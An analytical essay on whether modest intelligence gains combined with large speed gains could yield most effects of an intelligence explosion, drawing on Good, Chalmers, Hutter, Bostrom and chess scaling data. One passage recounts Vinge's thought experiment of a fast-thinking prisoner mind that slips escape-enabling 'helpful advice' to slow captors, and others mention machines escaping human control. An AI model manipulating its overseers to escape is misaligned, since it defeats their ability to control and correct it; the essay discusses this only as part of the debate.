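# Whether modest gains in intelligence and large gains in speed could produce most effects of an intelligence explosion

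## Chalmers's claim and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. A common doubt is that each generation would gain less than the one before, so intelligence would level off not far above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers responded to this doubt in one sentence in 2010. He wrote that even if intelligence rose only a little, machines that also thought much faster would bring about at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion, but he did not say which effects or how many.

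### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writings on the subject, Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959. His classic statement of it, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage.

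Good also assumed that exceeding human intelligence would be cheap. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost about twice as much. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had been even more optimistic, claiming that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage of extra cost would raise it to that of "the baby Newton and better". He gave no reason for either estimate. Yet he needed some such assumption to justify the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine may only be able to design a very slightly better one.

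Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the reasoning with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

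1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or lack of interest.

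Chalmers supports the first step mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to produce it faster. He bases the second step on the observation that engineers usually improve a program or learning method soon after they get it working.

The explosion itself happens in the third step, and there Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that a gain in intelligence brings an at least proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols close to his own, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest intelligence of any system that x could create. The thesis holds if, whenever a is more intelligent than b,

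G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If human intelligence is 1 and the best machine people can build is 1.1, that machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. By the thesis, it can then build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, which gives 1.21, and the next generation reaches 1.33. At this rate the 49th generation passes 100 times the human level, the multiple Chalmers uses as a stand-in for superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for one family of systems over the generations required.

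These percentages depend on a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom. The restriction is sensible but loose, and "10% more intelligent" is still only an illustration, because nobody could measure it.

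### Diminishing returns

Chalmers calls the ways this self-amplification might fail "structural obstacles". Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Higher levels might exist, but people might be unable to build the first system above their own, which he calls failure of takeoff. Or returns might diminish, with each gain smaller than the last. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit, and he sees no good reason why human designers should be stuck just below the point of takeoff. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will more likely be a lack of motive to build successors.

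His illustration is a series in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation multiplies the level by one plus its gain:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

After three generations the level is 18% above the start. After five it is nearly 21% above, and it would never reach 22%, however many generations followed. Ten doublings of speed, by contrast, multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A system 21% above the human level that thought 1,024 times as fast would do a year's worth of human thinking in about eight and a half hours. The comparison shows how differently the two quantities can grow if one runs into diminishing returns and the other does not, though it does not show that ten doublings of speed are easy to achieve.

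Halving the gain each generation is a harsh assumption. If gains shrank more gently, to 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (a tenth divided by the number of the generation), intelligence would have no ceiling, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. A post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a continuous version of this idea. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post suggests that designing machines may have diminishing returns, as chess does, and concludes that Good was not justified in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Limited gains in intelligence" can therefore mean either a ceiling or slow growth without one, though the difference hardly matters over a few decades.

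Chalmers defends proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped to produce the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers infers that a 10% gain might well lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. The example shows that small differences in ability can make large differences to what gets built. It is weaker evidence for the thesis, which concerns the intelligence of the thing built, because Turing's computers were not better designers than he was.

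In a symposium on the paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definitions require each new generation to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, so a shrinking series does not count as a series of generations. That is logically correct, but it only moves the difficulty, because if gains shrink, some system will eventually be unable to build a successor that meets the definition, and the proportionality thesis is false from there on. Chalmers accepts that the thesis is open to question in this way. He thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on it, and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since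 criticised at length the growth assumptions behind the explosion.

### The fallback and its missing argument

Chalmers ended his 2010 discussion of diminishing returns by saying that, even if returns do diminish, "a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed" would still bring "at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion".

Chalmers's 2010 claim is modest, because a single effect would make it true, and something much less than a fast superhuman mind might produce one. In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence would hit a low ceiling, leaving people with machines that combined a little intelligence with an immense memory and great speed. He still expected such machines to transform scientific research and trading methods. If that counts as producing "some of the effects", Chalmers's claim is hard to deny and not very informative.

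Two years later, Chalmers made a much stronger claim. He wrote that even near the limits of what better algorithms can do, "speed and population explosions alone might produce a system very close to AI++". A population explosion is a rapid growth in the number of AI systems. His example was a being that could do the work of the Manhattan Project in one second. He replaced the "will" of 2010 with "might", but the claim now extends almost to superintelligence (AI++) and includes the number of systems as well as their speed.

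Neither paper claims that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would produce *most* of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That claim lies between the two papers' positions. It is the one worth testing because it is not obviously true, and if it is true, evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence is much less reassuring than it first appears.

Chalmers gives no argument for the 2010 sentence. The following is a reconstruction, built to support "most":

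1. Gains in intelligence are limited.
2. Thinking speed rises greatly.
3. More thinking per calendar year can do most of what greater intelligence would do.
4. Steps other than thinking do not hold the results back.

So a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed produce most of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Unlike the other premises, Premise 1 describes the situation for which Chalmers wanted a fallback, and the conclusion does not become less likely if this premise is false. In that case the gains continue and the fallback is not needed. An ordinary intelligence explosion may follow, though defeaters could still prevent it.

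If premise 2 is false, the machines would be somewhat more intelligent than the best human thinkers but would work at roughly human speed. They would be useful, and a great many of them might be very useful, but that argument would depend on their number rather than their speed. Chalmers does describe how speed might increase, with faster machines designing still faster hardware, an idea he credits to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Whether real hardware could improve this way is an empirical question.

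Premise 3 is the main philosophical claim in the argument. If it is false, a fast mind can produce vast amounts of the kind of work people can already do, but nothing beyond that, however long it thinks. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge leaned towards this view. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of running fast. Similarly, Good thought low-ceiling machines would write music and poetry at great speed, but that most of it would look uninspired beside the work of gifted people. For an explosive development of science and art, he looked instead to specially bred men and women. Neither case settles whether premise 3 is true, because the dog and the low-ceiling machine both fall short of human intelligence,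 whereas the system in Chalmers's sentence starts at or above the human level, and humans, unlike dogs, have accumulated insight over centuries.

If premise 4 is false, faster thinking would still be held up by steps it cannot shorten, such as experiments, construction and court cases. Similar doubts have been raised about Good's own argument. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a defence of Good from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), discusses possible "limiting factors" compiled by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Slow steps would also hold back a true superintelligence, so a bottleneck counts against the comparison with an intelligence explosion only to the extent that a more intelligent system could find a way round it, say by designing one decisive experiment in place of fifty, and a merely faster one could not.

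### The effects to be tested

Premises 3 and 4 could each hold for one effect and fail for another, so each effect has to be assessed separately. Chalmers similarly argues that people care about the explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or being happy, and that it is a substantive question which of these would rise along with the ability to design machines. He and his predecessors mention many consequences, which fall into five groups.

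- Faster science and technology. Good predicted an "explosive" development, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, with medicine making giant strides every month. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases. An editor of the volume that carried Good's essay added a caution: some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time over them. (The example given was psychical research.)
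- Rapid economic growth. Chalmers mentions an end to poverty. Good took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He also foresaw unemployment, as did Vinge.
- Shifts of power. Good wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, for fear that several would come into conflict. Chalmers names an arms race of warring machines among the dangers. Vinge thought the military and economic advantage of each advance so compelling that a ban would merely hand it to someone else.
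- Humans unable to follow or steer events. Good's proviso about docility belongs here, and so does Vinge's "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that people learn about the challenges early, so that they need less time to get up to speed when decisions fall due.
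- Achievements that no human could reach at any speed. These are what the comparison with the mouse suggests: a mouse with unlimited time does not discover calculus, and there may be things that stand to human beings as calculus stands to the mouse.

The last group limits what "most" can mean. By definition, a human-level mind cannot reach these achievements through extra speed, so only the modest gain in intelligence could produce them. The group may be empty, because a human mind with enough time and good enough notes might be able to achieve anything a superintelligence could. Vinge would have disagreed, since he considered superhumanity the essence of the event and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Someone who weighs the effects as he did could grant the other four and still deny that they amount to most of what matters.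 The testable claim is therefore only that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would produce the first four effects on nearly the same scale as an intelligence explosion.

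## How speed, intelligence and numbers differ

The claim combines a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed, so testing it requires distinguishing the two. Speed is fairly easy to define as a speedup factor, s, which is how many times faster than a human a system does the same thinking. Numbers are even easier to define, as the count of copies working at once. Intelligence has no agreed measure, but Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions from across the cognitive sciences and found that they converged on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

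That definition does not mention time, although most real goals have a deadline. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers handles this by assuming that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so a rise in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a rise in intelligence. On that assumption, a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

The same paper also stipulates that intelligence be judged wholly by behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the first stipulation. If two systems take a one-hour exam, the faster one can do more thinking, so it gives better answers and behaves more intelligently. The two stipulations are consistent only if each system gets the same amount of subjective time, meaning time counted in its own steps of thought. One system is then more intelligent than another if it gets better results from the same number of steps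 and the same information, and faster if it completes those steps sooner.

### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

Hutter, an AI researcher who contributed to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, examined whether this separation holds up in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He considers an agent that observes and acts on an environment, and asks what happens if the agent, the environment or both speed up.

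Suppose the thinkers and their world speed up equally. His example is a society of simulated people in a simulated world, running on a computer that becomes twice as fast. Each thought takes half as long, but so does each simulated day, so the inhabitants notice nothing. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down, and the people in it would seem slower but no less intelligent. This is a pure speed explosion, in which nobody inside gets better at anything. Chalmers agreed in his 2012 reply that people inside might not detect a perfectly uniform speed-up, but he expected a real one to be uneven, leaving some unaccelerated processes for comparison.

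If only the environment speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing the agent down. Hutter compares this to working with colleagues who are slow to respond, where you would get more done if they answered faster. The agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it, so its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. It can also use only so much information.

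Speeding up the agent alone has the opposite effect. The agent gets less new information per hour of its own time, but it can think for longer about each observation, and by the outside clock its decisions should improve. This case matters for Chalmers's 2010 claim because the physical world will not speed up with the machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a falling teacup in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-metre fall, which takes just under half a second, would last about an hour and a quarter. The mind could think a lot in that time, but it would learn very little from the cup. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what an agent can do with scarce information, though he considers this much less clear than the limit in the opposite case.

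Speed and intelligence can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an agent that thinks for longer before each move can look just like one that thinks better. A chess program that searches ten times as many positions will usually choose better moves, and its opponent cannot tell whether the program has a faster processor or a better method. In principle, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search, so extra speed can keep improving play over a very wide range. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and extra speed cannot improve play after that.

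Most problems lie between these games. An "anytime algorithm" is a method whose answers improve as it gets more computing. Hutter points out that some methods reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined search and planning problems if they have unlimited computing, but tend to level off below it on realistic learning problems. So whether speed leads to intelligent decisions depends on the algorithm.

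An improvement in software can also affect only speed. For example, a programmer might rewrite a program so that it computes exactly the same answers in half the steps. Hutter asks whether the faster program is more intelligent but does not answer, and he concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

Formal theory does not supply the boundary between speed and intelligence. The measure Hutter uses scores each agent between zero and one for its expected performance across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) observes that the traditional framework places the agent's computation outside its environment, so the environment in effect pauses while the agent computes. An agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that takes a second,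 provided they make the same moves. This definition of intelligence excludes speed only by leaving out the situations in which speed matters.

Even so, the extremes are easy to tell apart. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a objection by Walsh, similar to Vinge's, that speeding up a dog's mind would not enable it to play chess. In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson reads Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster. That doubt would make no sense if intelligence and speed were the same thing.

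### Bostrom's three forms

The third chapter of Bostrom's book describes three kinds of superintelligence, one for each of the three quantities, and *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises them. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance is far beyond that of any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, but it isn't necessarily faster at the tasks they can do.

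Bostrom's example of speed is an emulated human brain on fast hardware. He writes that at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That last figure is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years.

To illustrate the effect of numbers, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He says that increasing Earth's actual population by 50% would fall far short of producing collective superintelligence.

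Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals. A larger brain does not guarantee more intelligence, since the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, according to the extract from his book in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He attributes much of human achievement to specific features of the brain's architecture, such as those that make complex language possible. A machine with another ability of comparable importance would be a quality superintelligence even if it ran at human speed.

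Bostrom allows that these forms can merge. If the people of MegaEarth became increasingly integrated, they might eventually form a single mind, and a gain in numbers would have become a gain in quality. *Superintelligence 5* questions whether collective superintelligence is a separate kind of improvement at all, since adding members seems to be a way of working faster or better.

Each form's "direct reach" is what it can do by itself. Bostrom thinks a speed superintelligence does best on long series of steps that must be done in order, and a collective superintelligence on work that divides into separate parts or benefits from many perspectives. He considers quality superintelligence the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other two. The three forms have equal "indirect reach", because each could in time develop the technology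 to create the others.

This claim of mutual reach does not support Chalmers's fallback, because it assumes that much more intelligent systems are possible and that designers can find them, while the fallback is for the case in which gains in intelligence are limited. Without that limit, a fast mind could build a more intelligent one, and every effect of an intelligence explosion would follow. But if intelligence has a ceiling, no amount of speed will let a mind build something above it. Bostrom also puts present-day humans in the same class, supposing that they will eventually create some form of superintelligence, so equal indirect reach does not indicate how long a system would take to create a more intelligent one.

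Speed does matter if intelligence has no ceiling but grows slowly. In the gentler series described earlier, intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double. If each generation takes two years of design work, doubling takes over 1,200 years at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, it takes about 15 months if the work is all thinking. A gain that is limited on a human timescale may therefore not stay limited when the designer is much faster.

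### The instant Manhattan Project

Chalmers imagines a being that does the work of the Manhattan Project in one second, which is more extreme than any of Bostrom's examples. The project built the first atomic bombs and took five years, with what he describes as hundreds of geniuses working on it. He thought such a being would be as far above humans as humans are above dogs, though not quite as far as humans are above mice.

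The speed this requires is easy to work out:

5 years × 365.25 days × 24 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 158 million seconds.

Each mind in Chalmers's example would have to run about 158 million times as fast as a human one, which takes slightly more than 27 doublings. If a single mind replaced the hundreds in the example and did the work of 300 scientists in turn, it would need another factor of 300, or about 47 billion in all, assuming it saved no time by avoiding meetings. For comparison, AI Impacts' extract from Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 operations a second and that of a modern processor at about two billion, a ratio of ten million. That ratio can't be taken as the speedup of a machine mind, since one step of thought may take many processor cycles, but the 158 million in Chalmers's example is still about 16 times as large.

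Even a less extreme example would be alarming, such as a team that could do the intellectual work of the Manhattan Project over a weekend. At 1,024 times human speed, five years of thinking would take about 43 hours.

Yet intellectual work was a small part of the project's spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time. The uranium works at Oak Ridge cost $1.19 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford cost $390 million. The design laboratory at Los Alamos cost $74 million and research and development, listed separately, cost $70 million, which together make up less than 8% of the total.

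The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that some 80% of the project's money went on plants for producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode. In a different breakdown, nearly three-quarters went on "plant", which he takes to be mostly construction and other one-off costs. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of science. He thinks Germany was not far behind in scientific understanding but came nowhere near an industrial programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

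So no being could literally do in a second what the project did, however fast it thought, because factories take time to build. The example works only for the thinking. The cost figures do not show exactly how much of the project was thinking, since designing the plants also took hard thought, and money is a poor guide to time. Better or longer thinking might also have reduced the amount of building. The project built three enrichment plants using different methods, as well as back-up heavy water plants that it hardly used during the war. Designers with centuries of subjective time might have known which route to choose.

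The example also shows Chalmers using "intelligence" in two ways. Under his 2010 stipulation, a being that differs from a team of human scientists only in speed is no more intelligent than they are, yet in 2012 he ranked such a being close to superintelligence. He recognized the difficulty, and cited the instant Manhattan Project as a reason to agree with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He proposed separating speed improvements from algorithmic improvements, which he thought people could do reasonably well, and then stipulating which of them count as increases in "intelligence".

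This is a good way to avoid an argument about a word, because the being can do the same things and has the same effects on the world whether we call it a superintelligence or a very fast AI+. Hutter's rewritten program remains hard to classify, because it is an algorithmic improvement that only adds speed. The simplest solution is to classify changes by their effect. If a system produces the same answers sooner, its speed has risen, whatever the cause. Chalmers's fallback needs this narrow meaning of intelligence. If speed counted as intelligence, a large gain in speed could not come with only a limited gain in intelligence.

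### Copies against serial speed

One mind at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 copies at human speed both do 1,000 hours of thinking in an hour, but the fast mind finishes sooner when each step of a task depends on the one before. If a proof has 1,000 such steps and each takes an hour at human speed, the fast mind finishes in an hour, while the copies need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

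Few tasks are so purely serial, but even a small serial part can make a large difference. Suppose that 100 hours of a 1,000-hour job have to be done in order, and that the other 900 divide perfectly. A thousand copies finish the 900 hours of work in 54 minutes, but the whole job takes them almost 101 hours. That is only about ten times as fast as one person, while the single fast mind again takes an hour.

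A fast mind can imitate a crowd by doing each member's share in turn, but the reverse is not possible. *Superintelligence 5* lists three disadvantages of numbers: the task has to be divided, the workers have to communicate, and none of them is as fast as a comparable fast mind. The post suggests that a person at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

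Copies are worth about as much as speed when a job divides into independent pieces that need no communication and no long chain of steps. For example, if the job is to check 1,000 unrelated contracts, a mind running 1,000 times faster reads them one after another, 1,000 copies read one each, and both finish at the same time. Even here the fast mind has a slight advantage, because it can apply what it learns from earlier contracts to later ones.

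*Superintelligence 5* considers a possible exception, since groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches and may do more productive thinking than any one member could. It suggests in response that a single fast system could also adopt different approaches at different times. This is plausible for a flexible system, but less so for one that keeps making the same mistake. In any case, the exception hardly applies to a crowd of identical copies.

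Hutter similarly argues that if all extra computing goes into adding simulated people, none of them becomes faster and the intelligence of each remains bounded. The larger society may still produce more inventions per year. It might even count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

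### Putting a number on parallel work

The usual way to express the weakness of numbers is a power law. If N workers of equal ability work in parallel, then

output ∝ N^λ, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1.

If λ were 1, twice as many workers would produce twice as much. If it were 0, extra workers would add nothing. With λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises output by about 41%, and 1,000 copies produce 1,000^0.5, or about 32 times as much as one. Economists use the same form in models of research, where λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Results are very sensitive to the value:

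| λ | Output of 1,000 copies (one copy = 1) | Copies needed to match one mind at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 million |
| 0.7 | 126 | 19,000 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Speed has no such exponent. If N copies each run s times as fast as a human, their output is proportional to s × N^λ, because a group that does everything s times as fast, including its meetings, does the same work in 1/s of the time. This is Hutter's case of speeding up agent and environment together, and the formula holds only if the work never has to wait for anything slower. If λ is less than 1, increasing speed raises output more than increasing the number of copies by the same factor. With λ = 0.5, for example, 100 copies at 10 times human speed produce 100 times as much as one person, while 10 copies at 100 times human speed produce 316 times as much.

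There is little evidence for any particular λ, and the 0.5 used here is an illustration. Measuring λ cleanly would require multiplying the number of researchers in a field while keeping the problems the same, which has rarely happened. *Superintelligence 5* reports finding little on how much more intelligent human systems become as they add people, beyond studies of team size, city size and scientific collaboration.

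A commenter on that post argued for a very low value. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. If so, total output hardly changed, adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing, and MegaEarth would gain little from its extra scientists. But he had not published the data, and lists of famous discoveries may reflect how many discoveries people can remember rather than how many were made.

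Other readers replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said he had published a simple experiment and then found that each later one in the field was far more complicated. A λ of zero implies that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which he also doubted.

Historical data alone cannot settle this dispute. Suppose the number of scientists rises 1,000-fold and the number of advances per year stays the same. That would be consistent with λ = 0 and problems no harder than before, with λ = 0.5 and each advance about 32 times as hard, or with λ = 1 and each advance 1,000 times as hard. Any estimate of λ from long-run trends therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly problems get harder.

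Figures for humans may also be a poor guide to copies of an AI system. Bostrom expects copies to avoid some of the friction in human groups, since they could share a common goal and exchange memories directly. In his example, a billion copies synchronise periodically, so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. That would raise λ. But copies that think alike would also tend to try the same ideas and miss the same errors, which would lower λ.

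## What more thinking time can replace

According to premise 3, more thinking per calendar year can do most of what greater intelligence would do. That depends on how much thinking time a lesser mind needs to match a better one, and on whether there are some results it could never produce, however much time it had.

### The dog's mind and the human with paper

The best-known reason to doubt premise 3 is the example of a fast-thinking dog in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge added that a dog's mind might produce something different if it were "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed, so his objection is to speed alone. Chalmers's claim combines speed with some improvement in the mind, although a limited gain in intelligence is presumably far smaller than the rewiring a dog would need.

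Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge treats speed as an important advantage. He imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for them. Vinge has little doubt that after some years of thinking, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to an escape. He also attributes the human advantage over other animals partly to speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. But people gained that speed through a new ability, modelling the world, so the comparison does not show what speed would have done without it.

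One reply to the dog example is that humans have passed a threshold of generality that dogs have not. People can put a thought into words, write it down, check it, teach it to others and resume the next day where they stopped. A dog's thousandth year of thinking would start from much the same place as its first. Human history fits this reply, since people with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors discovered calculus. But that history drew on billions of different people and a steady supply of new observations, so it does not show that one mind alone with its notes would get as far. Vinge guessed that a fast human-like mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times human speed would be tens of thousands of subjective years.

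A more formal reply is that a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation. Hutter assumes that everything in nature, including the human mind, is computable in principle. If so, that person could work through every step of a superintelligence's reasoning by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes how Alan Turing did something like this with chess. He devised the first algorithm for playing it, but the computers of the time could not run it, so he worked out each move on paper, which took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds per move, making it at least 180,000 times as fast, but it would choose the same moves.

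This reply proves less than it seems to. The clerk needs someone to supply the procedure, and following a procedure is much easier than finding one. The number of steps may also be far too large for any speedup to matter. Suppose a puzzle consists of n yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, which takes 2ⁿ trials. A solver who becomes s times faster can handle a slightly larger puzzle in the same time:

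n → n + log₂ s.

If a computer solves a puzzle by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, a 1,000-fold speedup lets it handle about ten more choices in the same time. A puzzle with 100 choices takes about 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second. At a trillion trials a second, it takes about 40 billion years, which is still nearly three times the age of the universe.

Real problems can be much worse than this. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein, a chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. A searcher working 1,000 times faster would still face the equivalent of 10²⁹⁷. Yet programs now predict the shapes of many proteins well, using methods that avoid trying every configuration. A fast mind could likewise spend its time looking for a better method than exhaustive search. So the clerk's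 ability to follow any procedure matters less than how readily extra time leads to good procedures, which is much harder to measure.

### What ten doublings buy in chess

Chess is a good place to start measuring, because programs have played it for decades and a standard scale, the Elo rating, compares their strength. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected share of the points is

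1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 400-point lead therefore means that the stronger player scores ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

Chess programs search a tree of possible moves that grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead. In an illustration by Thompson and colleagues, each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead (counting each player's move separately) means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Without shortcuts, a 1,000-fold speedup would let a program look only three moves further ahead.

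Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. At that rate, a 1,000-fold speedup, or three tenfold increases, would add about 730 points. When IBM engineers planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, they estimated a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase, which gives 600 points for the same speedup. By the Elo formula, the faster program would win about 97% of the available points against its slower self with a 600-point advantage, and over 98% with a 730-point advantage.

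Some of the gains that the historical comparison attributes to computing may have come from better methods, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, with far less computing than Deep Blue used. They also note that old programs play much better on new hardware. In chess, then, speed and better methods can substitute for each other.

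A cleaner test changes only the program's thinking time. Andreas Strangmüller did this in 2016 with the program Komodo 9.3, playing 3,000 games in each match, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *Doubling of time control* (2016), a forum thread about his experiment, reports a gain of 144 points from the first doubling and 133 from the second. Ten doublings at their average would add nearly 1,400 points, but the gains were already falling, so the true total is probably well below that. Some of the decline may come from the rating scale. In another thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair wrote that strong programs draw more of their games, and that the gains shrink much less if draws are left out.

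Ten doublings of thinking time would therefore probably add 600 to 730 rating points, perhaps more for a program that starts with very little time. In July 2021, the best program was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human had reached.

### Whether "linear" means small

Thompson and colleagues also studied Go and three economically valuable tasks. In all of them, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance. The right-hand column below shows each trend extended to a 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

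| Task | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from 1,000 times, if the trend held |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | about 730 points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | about 740 points |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 20 points |
| Three-day temperature forecast | error falls by 0.33°F | error falls by 1°F |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 129 percentage points |

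The last figure is impossible, since a success rate cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. It shows that a straight line can fit part of a trend without continuing for three more powers of ten. The drilling result also comes from only one company, and the researchers had adjusted it for wells getting harder to find each year. The protein result rests on five systems, which differed in their methods as well as in how much computing they used. The chess and weather trends have better support.

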